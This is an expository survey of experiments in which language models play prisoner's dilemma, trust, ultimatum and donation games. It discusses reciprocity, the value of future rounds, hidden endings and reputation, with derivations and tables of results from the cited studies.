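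They scored several aspects of behaviour, including these:

- A *nice* player is never the first to defect.
- A *forgiving* player cooperates again after an opponent's defection.
- A *retaliatory* player immediately answers an unprovoked defection with one of its own.

None of the models tended to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do and were especially forgiving and slow to retaliate when the opponent defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 was uncooperative and exploitative unless the opponent always cooperated.

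The opponents acted at random, so the models could not make them more or less cooperative. With the payoffs used earlier ($3, $1, $5 and nothing), cooperating with an opponent that cooperates 70% of the time earns $1.70 less per round on average than defecting, and gains nothing later. The models may still have treated cooperation with mostly cooperative opponents as an investment, since the prompt told them to seek the most points "in the long run" and did not reveal that the opponent was random.

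Llama 3 cooperated with the fully cooperative opponent even though that opponent was the most profitable one to exploit, so simple greed does not explain its behaviour. Repaying good conduct would explain it, and so would a strategic rule of cooperating until the first defection to keep a valuable partner. Only the last round of a game of known length could separate these explanations, but Fontana and colleagues' measures of behaviour cover whole games.

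*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) also entered models in a tournament against classical strategies, giving them the history of earlier moves and repeating each pairing 20 times. But tournament scores are a poor measure of reciprocity, because a player can earn the same total by repaying cooperation or by exploiting partners who never retaliate.

### Generous and extortionate partners

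In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) address this problem by measuring how a model's behaviour changes with its partner. They tested five small open models in 30-round prisoner's dilemmas. Three were *reasoning models*, which write out their reasoning before answering, and two were ordinary instruction-tuned models. Each model played 50 games against each of four programs, two generous and two extortionate.

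The generous programs start by cooperating, always cooperate after the model has cooperated, and sometimes cooperate after it has defected. The extortionate ones start by defecting. They cooperate often enough that the model gains by cooperating, but defect often enough to score higher than it does. For example, the harsher one cooperates with a probability of 69% after a round of mutual cooperation, and always defects after the model defects.

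Jung and colleagues use two scores. The first is the model's cooperation rate with generous partners minus its rate with extortionate ones. The second is how much less often the model cooperates after its partner betrays it than after mutual cooperation.

| Model | Type | Generous minus extortionate | Drop after betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (8B) | Reasoning | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled, 7B) | Reasoning | +0.33 | +0.47 |
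| Olmo 3 Think (7B) | Reasoning | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | Instruction-tuned | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |

Qwen3 distinguished strongly between partners and Olmo barely did, so reasoning alone does not make a model treat partners differently. Llama 3.1 cooperated more with extortionate partners than with generous ones, and more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. Jung and colleagues call this "passive compliance". Many models also accept low offers in the ultimatum game, and a habit of pleasing the other side could explain both behaviours.

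Qwen3's score doesn't reflect good strategy, because refusing to cooperate with an extortioner loses points. Given the programs' published probabilities, a player who always cooperates with the harsher extortionate program earns about 55 points on average over 30 rounds, while one who always defects earns 30. Against the more generous of the two generous programs, the totals are 90 and about 69. A self-interested player who knew the programs' rules would therefore cooperate with both almost until the end, and would score close to zero on the first measure.

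The high score is better evidence of reciprocity than of far-sighted self-interest, but inequality aversion predicts it too. A player who gives in to the extortioner earns 55 points while the extortioner earns about 113, whereas mutual defection leaves both with 30. A player with an envy parameter above roughly 0.43 would prefer mutual defection. Cooperating with a generous partner does not leave the player behind in this way.

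Simple copying would also produce a high score. A model that repeated its partner's last move would cooperate with a generous program throughout. With an extortionate one, it would eventually fall into mutual defection and stay there, even though giving in would raise its score.

Qwen3's written reasoning during the games often suggested that it had simply miscalculated. In several examples, it assumed a fixed chance that the partner would cooperate, worked out that defecting gives a higher payoff in the current round, and ignored the effect on later rounds. Jung and colleagues therefore added a reminder that maximising the immediate payoff may not produce the highest total. With the reminder, Qwen3's first score rose from 0.53 to 0.80, mainly because it kept cooperating with generous partners, while Llama 3.1 hardly changed.

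Qwen3 cooperated more when the reminder made it pay more attention to the future, which suggests that much of its cooperation was strategic. Yet its cooperation with extortionate partners collapsed with or without the reminder, although a correct calculation would have favoured continuing to cooperate. Qwen3 may have been retaliating, or it may never have worked out how the extortionate programs behaved.

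The prompt gave the exact number of rounds, so behaviour in the thirtieth and final round could have helped to distinguish repayment from strategy. Jung and colleagues plot cooperation round by round, but they calculate both scores from all 30 rounds combined.

### Repaying trust once

The second move of a one-off trust game is a more direct test, because there are no later rounds in which the trustee could benefit from having returned points. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) ran this game with ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard through their public websites between November 2023 and January 2024. All three models have since been replaced. Both players started with 12 points. The sender could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them, the researchers tripled the amount, and the trustee could then return any part of its total.

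With no assigned character, the models sent about half of their points, as people did. They returned between 23% and 32% of what they held, compared with 17% for people. A sender who gives up 8 points needs 22% back to break even, and so would typically gain by trusting a model but not by trusting a person.

It is tempting to read this as strong reciprocity. However, a receiver that dislikes inequality would also return more after receiving more:

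| Points sent | Sender then holds | Receiver then holds | Return that equalises | Share of receiver's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 8 | 24 | 8 | 33% |
| 8 | 4 | 36 | 16 | 44% |
| 12 | 0 | 48 | 24 | 50% |

To isolate repayment, researchers would need a control in which the players start with 4 and 36 points by chance and the second player decides how much to give. If the model gives as much there as it returns in the trust game, the sender's trust had no separate effect.

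The procedure raises another doubt, because each request had the chatbot play the one-shot game against itself 30 times in a single conversation. The chatbot may simply have been describing how such games usually go. The human comparison group is also narrow, consisting of 82 women from an earlier experiment on testosterone.

The repeated version provides evidence against stable reciprocity. Players met the same partner for six rounds. When human receivers returned 10 percentage points more, senders increased what they sent in the next round by about 14 points. Human receivers also responded to senders, though less strongly, returning about 3 points more for every 10 extra points sent. The default models showed little of this:

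| Player | Sender's response to a 10-point higher return | Receiver's response to 10 points more sent |
|---|---|---|
| People | +14.3 | +3.2 |
| ChatGPT-4 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Claude | −2.3 | +1.0 |
| Bard | −0.5 | +0.3 |

Claude sent less after a more generous return. In a variant where a die roll could end the game early, Bard's response as a receiver changed from slightly positive to clearly negative. Ou and colleagues conclude that the occasional signs of adaptation were probably random. These estimates cover the whole repeated game, so they don't show what a receiver does in the sixth round, when repayment can no longer encourage more trust.

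The models were generous by default, but how much they returned seems to have depended more on the character they were assigned than on what the sender had done. When told to be selfish, Claude returned nothing in the one-shot game and ChatGPT-4 returned 7%. The three models returned between 37% and 50% when told to be unselfish.

### The missing tests of intention

Neither the small ultimatum game of Falk and colleagues nor Blount's comparison with a random device appears to have been tried on a language model. The usual ultimatum prompts cannot replace these tests. Wang and colleagues asked responders for the smallest amount they would accept out of $100, and *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) does the same. In both cases, the responder does not learn what else the proposer could have offered, so its answer cannot depend on those alternatives.

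Running the designs on a model would be easy, and the main results would be fairly simple to interpret:

| Result in a one-off game | Most direct interpretation |
|---|---|
| The model refuses 8–2 equally often whatever the alternative | It judges the outcome, or applies a fixed threshold |
| It refuses 8–2 more often when 5–5 was available | It responds to what the proposer chose to do |
| It refuses a person's 8–2 but accepts the same split from a random device | It responds to intention |
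| It refuses both equally often | It objects to the inequality itself |
| It accepts every offer | It follows the textbook, or wants to please, and the test cannot detect reciprocity |

The last result is a serious risk. GPT-4o was willing to accept $1 out of $100, so it would probably accept 8–2 in every version. Mistral-7B has the opposite problem, since it refused even equal splits in Bin Tareaf's audit. The researchers would first have to find an offer that the model sometimes refuses, and then vary the alternatives to that offer.

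Even a clear effect of the alternative could have a simpler cause. Mentioning 5–5 in the prompt may remind a model of the usual fair split and make 8–2 look worse by comparison, without any judgement of the proposer. The two designs could be combined to test this, with a random device choosing between 8–2 and 5–5. The model would then read about the same alternative but have nobody to blame. If it often refused 8–2 when a person chose it but rarely when the device did, that would be good evidence that the proposer's responsibility matters.

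New amounts and an unfamiliar story would make it harder for a model to repeat the known human results. Testing repayment as well as punishment would also help. For example, in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the partner could move first and cooperate, so that the model earns $5 if it defects and $3 if it cooperates. The model might cooperate when the partner chose to cooperate, but defect when a random device made that choice for the partner. Because the payoffs are identical in both cases, neither future earnings nor inequality aversion could explain the difference.

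## Repeated play and the value of future rounds

A player with no concern for fairness may still share in one round to protect what it expects to earn from the same partner in later rounds. Researchers can test for this motive by keeping a game's payoffs fixed and varying only δ, the chance that another round follows. A model that protects its future earnings should cooperate when δ is high and stop when δ is zero.

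### When cooperation pays

According to the folk theorem, self-interested players can sustain almost any arrangement if they are likely enough to meet again. The probability required depends on the payoffs.

For the prisoner's dilemma, let *T* be the payoff of a lone defector, *R* the payoff of mutual cooperation and *P* the payoff of mutual defection. Suppose both players cooperate until one of them defects, after which both defect forever. A player who defects gains *T* − *R* now and loses *R* − *P* in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

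*T* − *R* ≤ (*R* − *P*) × δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms with δ gives

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

The economist Pedro Dal Bó published an experiment on this condition in 2005. With payoffs of 100 for a lone defector, 65 for mutual cooperation and 35 for mutual defection, the threshold is 35/65, or about 0.54.

| δ | Expected later rounds | Gain from defecting now | Expected later loss | Can cooperation pay? |
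|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 35 | 0 | No |
| 0.5 | 1 | 35 | 30 | No, but only just |
| 0.75 | 3 | 35 | 90 | Yes |

Punishments milder than permanent defection need a higher δ. If the players returned to cooperation after a single round of punishment, a defector would lose at most 30 points, and defecting would always be worth it. Two rounds of punishment are enough only if δ is at least about 0.69.

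Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible but not certain. Constant defection is also an equilibrium at every δ, because nobody gains by cooperating alone. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation among language models, therefore distinguishes the outcomes an equilibrium can support from the one players select.

If the players know which round is the last, backward induction leads to defection throughout. People don't always play that way, and some theorists have proposed other solutions. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) derives a condition under which full cooperation survives in a game of *H* rounds, using the paper's own definition of equilibrium:

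(*H* − 1)(*R* − *P*) ≥ 2(*T* − *R*)

With the payoffs above, the left side is 30 in a two-round game and 90 in a four-round game, and the right side is 70. By this standard, cooperation can survive in four rounds but not in two.

### When refusing a low offer pays

Future rounds can also give a responder a selfish reason to reject an unfair offer. Suppose a proposer can offer either a high share *h* or a low share *l* in each round. A responder who accepts *l* once will receive *l* in every later round. If the responder rejects *l*, both players get nothing in that round, but the proposer offers *h* from then on.

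Accepting is worth *l*/(1 − δ) in total. Rejecting is worth δ*h*/(1 − δ), because the higher payments start one round later. Rejecting therefore pays if

δ > *l*/*h*

With a high offer of 0.5 and a low offer of 0.2, the threshold for δ is 0.4. At δ = 0.75, rejecting earns 1.5 on average, compared with 0.8 for accepting.

The same formula predicts an acceptance threshold. A responder who expects one rejection to bring offers of *h* should refuse anything below δ*h*, which is 37.5% of the sum if *h* is half and δ is 0.75. A responder with a fixed norm would have the same threshold at every δ.

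All this assumes that the proposer gives way after one refusal. The threshold for δ rises from 0.4 to about 0.63 if it takes two refusals, and to about 0.74 if it takes three.

A stubborn proposer can use the same reasoning against the responder. Suppose the responder rejects the first low offer and then gives in. A proposer who keeps offering *l* loses one round's income and then keeps 1 − *l* per round, instead of the 1 − *h* it would keep by offering the high share. The proposer earns more by holding out if δ is above (1 − *h*)/(1 − *l*), which is 0.625 with the same offers. Above that value, each side has a reason to hold out if it expects the other to yield.

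This second threshold is the critical value in the evolutionary analysis by Mandal and colleagues, who studied a repeated game with two possible offers and two possible demands. Below it, two kinds of fair population can resist players who always offer and demand little. Proposers in both copy the responder's last demand, while responders always demand half in one and copy the proposer's last offer in the other. Above the threshold, only the population whose responders always demand half stays fair, because responders who copy the last offer lower their demands to match a proposer who keeps offering little.

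A longer future can make fairness less common. Mandal and colleagues simulated populations of 50 proposers and 50 responders, with a low offer of 5%. When payoffs strongly affected which strategies spread, fairness was more common at δ = 0.3 than at δ = 0.9. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a long future usually helps cooperation.

Their model is simple. Players remember only one move and choose simultaneously, so the responder decides without seeing the offer. No fair population in the model could resist every kind of unfair newcomer. But they point to a human experiment with a similar pattern, in which tough responders rejected even many fair offers to build a reputation that would bring them more.

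*Stochastic ultimatum game* (Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty, 2026) presents a related model in which the responder moves after the offer and the players divide a renewable resource. Agreements use up the resource, and refusals let it recover. When the resource grows slowly, refusing a low offer therefore has the second benefit of helping to restore the larger supply that the players will divide later.

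### Dal Bó's experiment with language models

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) provides the most direct comparison between people and models. It repeated Dal Bó's experiment with six models, since replaced by newer ones. The prompts closely followed the original instructions and told each model that it was an undergraduate at UCLA. Points were exchanged at 200 to the dollar.

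In some sessions, the prompt gave the chance, δ, that a match would continue after each round. At δ = 0.75, for instance, the experimenters would roll a four-sided die and end the match if it showed a 4. In other sessions, the prompt stated the exact number of rounds. Matches with δ values of 0, 0.5 and 0.75 had the same expected lengths as fixed games of one, two and four rounds.

Each session had 24 players, four from each model, who met a new partner in every match. The researchers ran the treatments in both increasing and decreasing order to control for learning. The table shows how often people and models cooperated. The human figures are given as Zheng and colleagues report them.

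| Expected rounds | People, random end | People, fixed end | Models, random end | Models, fixed end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (δ = 0) | 9% | 10% | 33% | 16% |
| 2 (δ = 0.5) | 27% | 10% | 38% | 21% |
| 4 (δ = 0.75) | 38% | 21% | 38% | 24% |

People cooperated more as δ rose. They treated the two versions of the one-round game almost identically, as expected, since a match with no chance of continuing is a one-round game. Incentives do not fully explain their behaviour, since 27% cooperated at δ = 0.5, where the threat of permanent punishment does not quite deter a selfish player. In the fixed-length games, cooperation stayed at 10% for two rounds and rose to 21% for four, in line with the alternative condition for known endings.

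The models cooperated twice as often at δ = 0 as in the one-round game, although the payoffs were the same and neither game had a second round. The incentives cannot explain that difference, so something in the text probably does. Zheng and colleagues suggest that phrases about the future triggered a cooperative habit even though there were no later rounds.

The step from δ = 0.5 to 0.75 supports this reading. A player who calculated the value of future rounds should change behaviour most at this step, because it crosses the threshold of 0.54. People's cooperation rose by 10 percentage points, but the models' stayed at 38%.

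These averages hide very large differences between models:

| Model | One round | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 31% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 63% | 65% | 66% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 31% | 48% | 37% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13% | 3% | 23% | 14% | 21% |
| o1 | 0% | 3% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 2% |

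The gap between δ = 0 and the one-round game comes almost entirely from the two Claude models. The other four models cooperated in about 9% of rounds in both conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated almost every time the prompt described a random ending, whatever the probability, but in fewer than 40% of rounds when the prompt stated the number of rounds. It seems to have responded to the type of game and ignored the value of δ.

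Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperation doesn't look like reciprocity either. Over a session, its copies met players from all six models, many of which usually defected. A reciprocator would have retaliated in the longer matches, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet still cooperated in 99% of rounds at δ = 0.75.

o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which both reason at length before answering, had the opposite problem. Defection was the correct selfish choice at δ = 0, and they nearly always defected. But they also defected at δ = 0.75, where mutual cooperation pays each player almost twice as much per round. With so many defectors among their partners, this may have been a sensible response, so the result doesn't show that they ignored the future. They may have learned the textbook answer to the prisoner's dilemma and applied it everywhere.

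The similarity between people and models at δ = 0.75 is largely a coincidence. One model almost always cooperated and three rarely did, for an average of 38%.

The explanation based on wording has some gaps. The paper's appendix prints the full prompt only for δ = 0.75, so it is unclear how the prompt described a die roll that always ended the match. If the models could still see their earlier matches, carry-over from longer games is another possible cause, because δ = 0 came last in one of the two orders. Each model made only about 32 decisions in each one-round treatment. That is enough to establish Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rise from 12 cooperative choices to 32, but GPT-4o's rise from 7 to 10 could easily be chance.

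### Gemini and GPT as the future shrinks

In a different experiment, one model did respond strongly to δ. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments against ten classical strategies such as tit-for-tat. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, so the threshold for cooperation was (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. The prompt gave each model the payoffs, the chance that the match would end, and the moves so far.

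Each tournament had 24 players and five phases. After every phase, successful strategies gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. The table shows how often the two newer models cooperated.

| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 88% |
| 75% | 77% | 87% |
| 25% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini cooperated in most rounds when δ was above 0.5 and hardly ever when it was below, which is what we would expect if it cooperated to gain from future rounds. Hostile partners cannot explain the drop, because at δ = 0.25 about three quarters of all moves are opening moves, which a model makes before it has seen its partner act.

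GPT-4o mini appears to have done the reverse. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe its play as becoming more cooperative when it should have become less so. But most of the rise in cooperation may come from the matches being shorter. GPT-4o mini nearly always continued to cooperate after mutual cooperation. After a partner exploited it, it cooperated only 16%, 19% and 17% of the time in the three tournaments, though the last figure rests on only about six decisions. Its response to a partner's last move therefore changed little. In long matches, it had time to meet defection and retaliate, which lowered its average cooperation. In very short ones, most of its choices were cooperative opening moves. GPT-4o mini is better described as insensitive to δ than as unusually trusting when the future is short.

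This insensitivity was a disadvantage in the tournament. At δ = 0.25, GPT-4o mini disappeared after the second phase, while Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16.

The models' written explanations fit their behaviour to some extent. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify about 3,200 of them. At δ = 0.25, Gemini referred to the length of the game in 146 of the 148 explanations on which the classifiers agreed. At δ = 0.75, Gemini cooperated 63% of the time when it mentioned the length and 82% of the time when it didn't. GPT-4o mini sometimes noted that the match would probably end but cooperated anyway, because this "could foster trust".

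A model can mention the horizon and still miscalculate its value. In one match at δ = 0.75, Gemini cited the 25% chance of the match ending as a reason to maximise its points in the short term. But its opponent was playing a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, and returning to cooperation would have earned Gemini more on average.

Gemini could also have applied a simple rule from the literature, such as "defect when the game is likely to end soon". Changing the payoffs while keeping δ at 0.25 would help test this. If a lone defector received 3.5 instead of 5, the threshold would fall to 0.2, and cooperation could again earn more than defection. A model that calculated from the payoffs might then cooperate, while one that followed the rule would still defect.

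Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of these tournaments only once, and the mix of opponents changed as strategies multiplied or died out. The collapse in Gemini's cooperation is too large for either to matter much, but the smaller difference between δ = 0.9 and δ = 0.75 is less certain.

### Knowing about the future and planning for it

A model can know that more rounds are likely and still choose as if the current one were the last. Kang (2026) examines this mathematically in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*. Under certain conditions, an agent that predicts its partner's next move and picks the best immediate reply will settle into an equilibrium of the single-round game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection. To sustain cooperation, the agent has to compare plans that extend over many rounds.

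Kang tested this with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, using three procedures. In the first, the model chose directly, with its usual reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the partner's next move before choosing. In the third, it inferred the partner's strategy from the record, and the procedure then simulated future rounds to find the best plan. Copies of the model played each other in five repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

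Kang reports that the simulations confirmed the predictions. However, the third procedure did much of the planning for the model and gave it a set of strategies to consider. Its success shows that the value of future rounds can make a language-model agent cooperate, but not that models cooperate for this reason without such help.

Other experiments suggest that the incentive has an uneven effect. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) varied δ from 0.70 to 0.95 in a repeated trust game. Most models scored best at about 0.925, where a match lasts 13 rounds on average, and cooperation was also near its peak. Beyond that point, longer matches helped some models and hurt others. In theory, a longer future doesn't make cooperation harder to sustain, so the declines probably have another cause.

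One candidate is the growing record of past moves. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), seven open models played social dilemmas with a 99% chance of another round. The prompts stated this probability and told the models to aim for long-term rewards. The researchers varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80, and found that seeing more rounds reduced cooperation. The value of future rounds doesn't depend on how many past rounds a model can see, so a change in that value cannot explain the effect.

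The prospect of many future rounds also gives a player no reason to cooperate if nobody can respond to what that player did. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) includes games in which players have no record of one another and cannot count on meeting the same partner again. All the reasoning models defected consistently in the open-ended version, as self-interest predicts. Letting third parties learn of past play can create an incentive to cooperate, but that incentive comes from concern for reputation.

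### Hidden endings

Some researchers fix the number of rounds but don't tell the models what it is. This makes the games easy to compare, but it changes what cooperation means.

| What the model knows | Self-interested prediction | Meaning of cooperation in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| The exact number of rounds | Defection throughout, by backward induction | Future earnings do not explain it |
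| The value of δ | Cooperation is possible if δ is high enough | Future earnings may explain it |
| Nothing about the ending | It depends on the model's own guess | It cannot be interpreted without knowing that guess |

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) found this problem in their own earlier work. Seven models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, played 400 repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which they could exchange messages. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt showed only the current round number.

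The first version of the paper judged the models' cooperation against backward induction, which would require defection in all 15 rounds. The corrected version withdraws this comparison because backward induction requires players to know which round is the last, and the models did not. A model that cooperates in round 15 may be protecting what it expects to earn in later rounds.

The correction also changed the results. A limit on response length had left 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 answers empty, and the software recorded each empty answer as a defection. Among valid responses, cooperation was about 95% in the first two rounds and still about 90% in the last five. The original records, which counted the empty answers, showed cooperation falling to 76%, and this could look like players defecting as the end approaches.

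That stability is consistent with a repeated-game incentive, since the models had no reason to expect the game to end. A habit of cooperating would produce the same pattern. Telling the models in round 14 that one round remained would distinguish the two explanations, at least for models that understand the incentive.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses a similar design, in which two agents can attack or do nothing for up to 10 periods without knowing the limit. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents that were not told the number of rounds behaved as if they switched at random between short-sighted and long-term play. The behaviour also depended heavily on the model, so researchers cannot assume that every model fills in the missing information in the same way.

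Even when prompts state the horizon, differences in expected length can confound a comparison. The prompts in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describe either 10 rounds or an 80% chance of another round after each one. The second version lasts five rounds on average, so a difference in behaviour could come from the shorter expected length as well as from the uncertainty.

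### From cooperation to dividing a sum

Nearly all of this evidence concerns cooperation, usually in the prisoner's dilemma. None of these experiments with language models varied δ in a repeated ultimatum game. Gemini's behaviour shows that a model can respond to the value of future rounds, but it is weak evidence of how Gemini would divide $100.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the main obstacle to cooperation is the temptation to cheat. When two players divide a sum, they also disagree about which agreement to reach, and repetition alone does not settle that. If a proposer always offers 20%, even after a rejection, a self-interested responder does best to accept every time, however long the game is likely to last.

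A repeated-game incentive can therefore explain why a proposer keeps to a fair arrangement once the responder expects it, but not why the two players settled on an equal split. A learned norm could explain the equal split, and the incentive could then keep both players to it, so a model's equal offers in a long negotiation may have both origins.

The responder's behaviour would be easier to test. A responder who protects its future income should refuse more offers as δ rises and accept any positive offer in a round it knows to be the last. Many models accept almost anything in a single ultimatum game, but they might refuse low offers from a partner they expect to meet again. The one-shot results cannot rule this out, because refusing money in a single game brings no later reward.

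## Reputation and being observed by others

A negotiator that will never meet the same partner again may still gain by dealing fairly if later partners find out how it behaved. Researchers discuss this as reputation, a term that covers two abilities. An agent can use a partner's record to decide how to treat that partner, as a lender does when checking a credit history. It can also change its own behaviour because that behaviour will go on record, as a borrower does by paying every bill on time before applying for a mortgage.

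Reputation concern means protecting one's own record, while responding to how a partner has treated others is indirect reciprocity. Researchers test a model for indirect reciprocity by varying what it knows about its partner's record, but to test for reputation concern they have to vary who will learn of the model's choice.

### Why it pays to be known for refusing

Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, studied reputation in an evolving population. Each player has a fixed share it offers as proposer and a fixed minimum share it accepts as responder. Players who earn more leave more copies of themselves.

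When proposers have no information about past deals, selection drives both numbers down, much as fair play can decline in the one-shot mini-ultimatum game described earlier. Refusing a low offer doesn't help a responder later, because the next proposer doesn't know about the refusal.

Fair offers can spread if proposers sometimes learn which offers a responder has accepted before. A proposer who knows that a responder once took $2 has little reason to offer $5, so accepting $2 now can lead to lower offers later.

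As a simplified example, suppose all proposers offer $5 out of $10 unless they know that the responder accepts $2, in which case they offer $2. If they know this with probability *w*, a responder who accepts $2 gets 5 − 3*w* dollars on average, while one who insists on $5 always gets $5. The two earn the same if proposers never know (*w* = 0), but any higher probability favours the responder who insists on $5.

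Now suppose that a fraction *x* of proposers offer $2 to everyone. The demanding responder refuses these offers and loses $2 each time, so insisting on $5 pays only if

3*w*(1 − *x*) > 2*x*

| Proposers who offer $2 to everyone | Insisting on $5 pays if *w* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 20% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 60% or more | Never |

Information therefore helps preserve fairness most where fair offers are already common. If proposers also raised their offers to responders known to refuse low offers, insisting on $5 would be worthwhile in more cases.

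A reputation for refusing low offers is valuable because it can lead later proposers to offer more. In a single game, backward induction implies that a threat to refuse $2 is not credible. With a public record, refusing costs the responder $2 today but can bring an extra $3 from each later proposer who would otherwise have offered $2.

In this model, responders benefit from protecting a reputation for toughness rather than kindness. Proposers make fair offers because of the responder's record, and their own records don't matter. A fair offer to a responder with a known history of refusals may therefore come only from caution about rejection.

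### People under observation

*The nature of human altruism* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) compares ultimatum games in which proposers knew the responder's past decisions with games in which they did not. Human responders had higher acceptance thresholds when they could build a reputation. The payoffs within each game were the same, so a fixed dislike of inequality cannot explain the increase. Reputation cannot explain all human rejections, since people also refuse some low offers in anonymous one-shot games.

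Observation also affects giving in the dictator game. The recipient ordinarily doesn't know who the dictator is, but the experimenter can usually find out. In *Preferences, Property Rights, and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1994) used a procedure in which not even the experimenter could tell who had given what, and dictators gave less. This suggests that some of the usual generosity is meant to look good to the experimenter, although elaborate secrecy may also make people think that keeping the money is acceptable.

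Researchers cannot copy this procedure exactly with a language model because they read every answer. They can only tell the model that its choice is anonymous, which doesn't guarantee that it will respond as if that were true.

### Public and private choices

Jung and colleagues tested both abilities in their study of five small open models. Each trial was a single prisoner's dilemma against a stranger. The prompt gave the stranger's recent moves and a public score between −5 and 5, which rose by one for each cooperative move and fell by one for each defection. The researchers told the model in half of the trials that its choice would be recorded and shown to future opponents, and in the other half that its choice was anonymous and unrecorded.

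| Change in cooperation | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger has a high score instead of a low one | +53 points | +37 points |
| Model's own choice is public instead of private | +12 points | +4 points |

Both groups responded much more to the stranger's record than to the effect on their own record. Indirect reciprocity explains why the models cooperated more with high scorers, and so does a habit of matching the move they expect from the other player. Self-interest does not explain it, because defecting always gives a higher payoff in a single round.

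The 12-point increase, which appeared at most levels of the stranger's score, is modest evidence that the reasoning models take reputation into account. The instruction-tuned models were less consistent, and at some scores they cooperated more in private. In private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against a stranger with a perfect score of 5 than against one with a 4. Jung and colleagues suggest that the models were exploiting a highly trustworthy partner when doing so could not hurt their reputation.

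Reputation had no consequences in this experiment, because each game lasted one round and no future opponent saw the record. The models responded to a sentence in the prompt. Their response could reflect a learned habit or a guess at the desired answer, without any interest in later partners. The same is true of any model that is fairer when told that someone is observing it.

The scoring rule is another possible cause. The public notice included the rule that cooperating would add 1 to the model's reputation and defecting would subtract 1. A model that mistakenly added these points to its payoffs would count 4 for either choice against a cooperator (3 + 1 or 5 − 1), and 1 for cooperating or 0 for defecting against a defector. Cooperation would then score at least as well as defection in the current round, regardless of any effect on later rounds. A notice without numbers would avoid this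 problem.

### Gossip with consequences

In other experiments, later partners really could learn how an agent had behaved and act on it. The agents in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* play the donation game, in which a donor chooses whether to help a recipient, at a cost *c* to the donor and with a benefit *b* to the recipient. After each round, the donor and recipient swap roles and move to new partners, and no pair meets twice. The recipient also publishes a message about the donor in one of five tones, with the more negative tones signalling disapproval. Future donors can read these messages before deciding whether to help. The prompts tell every agent to pursue its own interests.

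The paper derives when a selfish agent should donate. Suppose donors help only those who have never refused to help, and recipients report truthfully. An agent that donates pays *c* now and receives *b* in the next round, when it is the recipient. An agent that refuses saves *c* but gets no help from then on. If δ is the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the present one, donating pays if

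δ*b* ≥ *c*, or δ ≥ *c*/*b*

With a cost of $1 and a benefit of $3, δ must be at least one third. Everyone refusing to give is also an equilibrium, like constant defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because a good record is worthless if nobody rewards it. Recipients have no direct reason to tell the truth, since they will never meet the donor again.

In the open-ended game without gossip, the reasoning models consistently defected, but the ordinary chat models varied. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never donated, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite donated 8% of the time, and GPT-4o Mini donated 36% of the time. Reputation cannot explain GPT-4o Mini's donations, because its future partners had no way of learning about them.

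According to the paper, gossip consistently increased cooperation in tests with eight models, and agents gradually stopped helping persistent defectors. Reasoning models tended to cooperate when a good reputation would benefit them and to hold back when it would not, while chat models sometimes cooperated even when they could not benefit. The reasoning models' pattern is what we would expect if they were concerned about reputation. It is stronger evidence of that concern than a response to being told that their behaviour is public, because the gossip affected later rounds.

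But gossip gives agents a reason to protect their own reputations and also gives them information about everyone else's. An agent that helped anyone with good reviews could become more cooperative without caring about its own reviews. Some prompts also explained the game's equilibria, so the agents had less strategic reasoning to do themselves.

An older experiment shows that populations of agents can cooperate even when, by this kind of reasoning, they shouldn't. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural evolution of cooperation among LLM agents*, had successive generations of agents play a donor game in which they could see how their peers had recently behaved. The most successful agents survived into the next generation, and newcomers could learn from their strategies. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which earned more than those of GPT-4o, though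 newer models have since replaced all three.

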